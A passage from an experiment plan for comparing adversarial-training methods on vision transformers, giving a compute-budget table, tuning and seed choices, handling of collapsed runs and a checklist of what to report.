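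The work has four stages. The last column expresses the cost in standard training runs of 300 epochs.

| Stage | Runs | Passes per image in each run | Total passes per image | Equivalent standard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training for the clean start | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Eight short cells, two weight decays | 16 | 150 | 2,400 | 8 |
| Eight long cells | 8 | 900 | 7,200 | 24 |
| Two more seeds for four long cells | 8 | 900 | 7,200 | 24 |
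| Total | 33 | | 17,100 | 57 |

The group runs the standard training itself so it can keep 1% of the training images out of every stage. It uses those images to choose the weight decays, the checkpoints and each method's best recipe. The final stage repeats both methods under both chosen recipes, which gives three seeds for each of the two matched gains and for the tuned gain. If both methods do best with the same recipe, four extra runs are enough. The repeated cells also provide a shared estimate of $\sigma$ that is more reliable than one from three runs of a single cell.

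XCiT-S12 takes about as much computation per image as ViT-S, and its 220 passes took 19.5 hours on 64 TPUv4 cores. At that speed, the whole plan would take about two months. Many groups don't have that much computing time, so they would need to choose carefully which runs to drop.

Running the usual balanced half of the sixteen cells would not separate the interaction between method and augmentation from the one between initialization and schedule, which may well be large. It is better to fix initialization and schedule, and run both methods with both augmentations. With clean initialization and the long schedule, these four runs take as much compute as twelve standard runs. They measure the interaction between method and augmentation directly, though only for that initialization and schedule and with one seed.

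The baseline cells would be useful even if the new loss failed. They include the 300-epoch run with basic augmentation that is missing from Singh, Croce and Hein's experiments.

The choice of weight decay is a weak point in the plan. A 300-epoch run applies the decay six times as often as a 50-epoch run, so the value that works best in the short runs may be too strong for the long ones. Testing both values in the long cells would add 24 standard runs to the compute budget.

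If the new loss needed a fourth pass per batch, the long baseline would get 400 epochs to match its compute. Robust overfitting could make the longer run worse, so the group should train the baseline for both 300 and 400 epochs and use the better result. If a run collapses, the group should report the collapse rather than count it as a 40-point gain for the other method. It should then apply any fix, such as a longer warm-up, to both methods.

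| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Library and version, every augmentation setting, and whether the weight decay includes the learning rate |
| Search | Ranges, number of trials and total passes for each method, including collapsed runs |
| Computation | Passes with and without the starting weights, hours and hardware |
| Accuracy | Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 for the chosen and the last checkpoint, for every seed |
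| Attack checks | Images that only Square Attack broke, accuracy at 16/255, and accuracy against an unseen $\ell_2$ attack |
| Gains | The matched gain for each of the eight recipes and the tuned gain, with standard errors |
| Single images | For each test image, whether each model withstood the attack |

The last item is a small file with 5,000 ones and zeros for each model. Other researchers can use it to apply the paired formula to any two of the models, including pairs the original group never compared.
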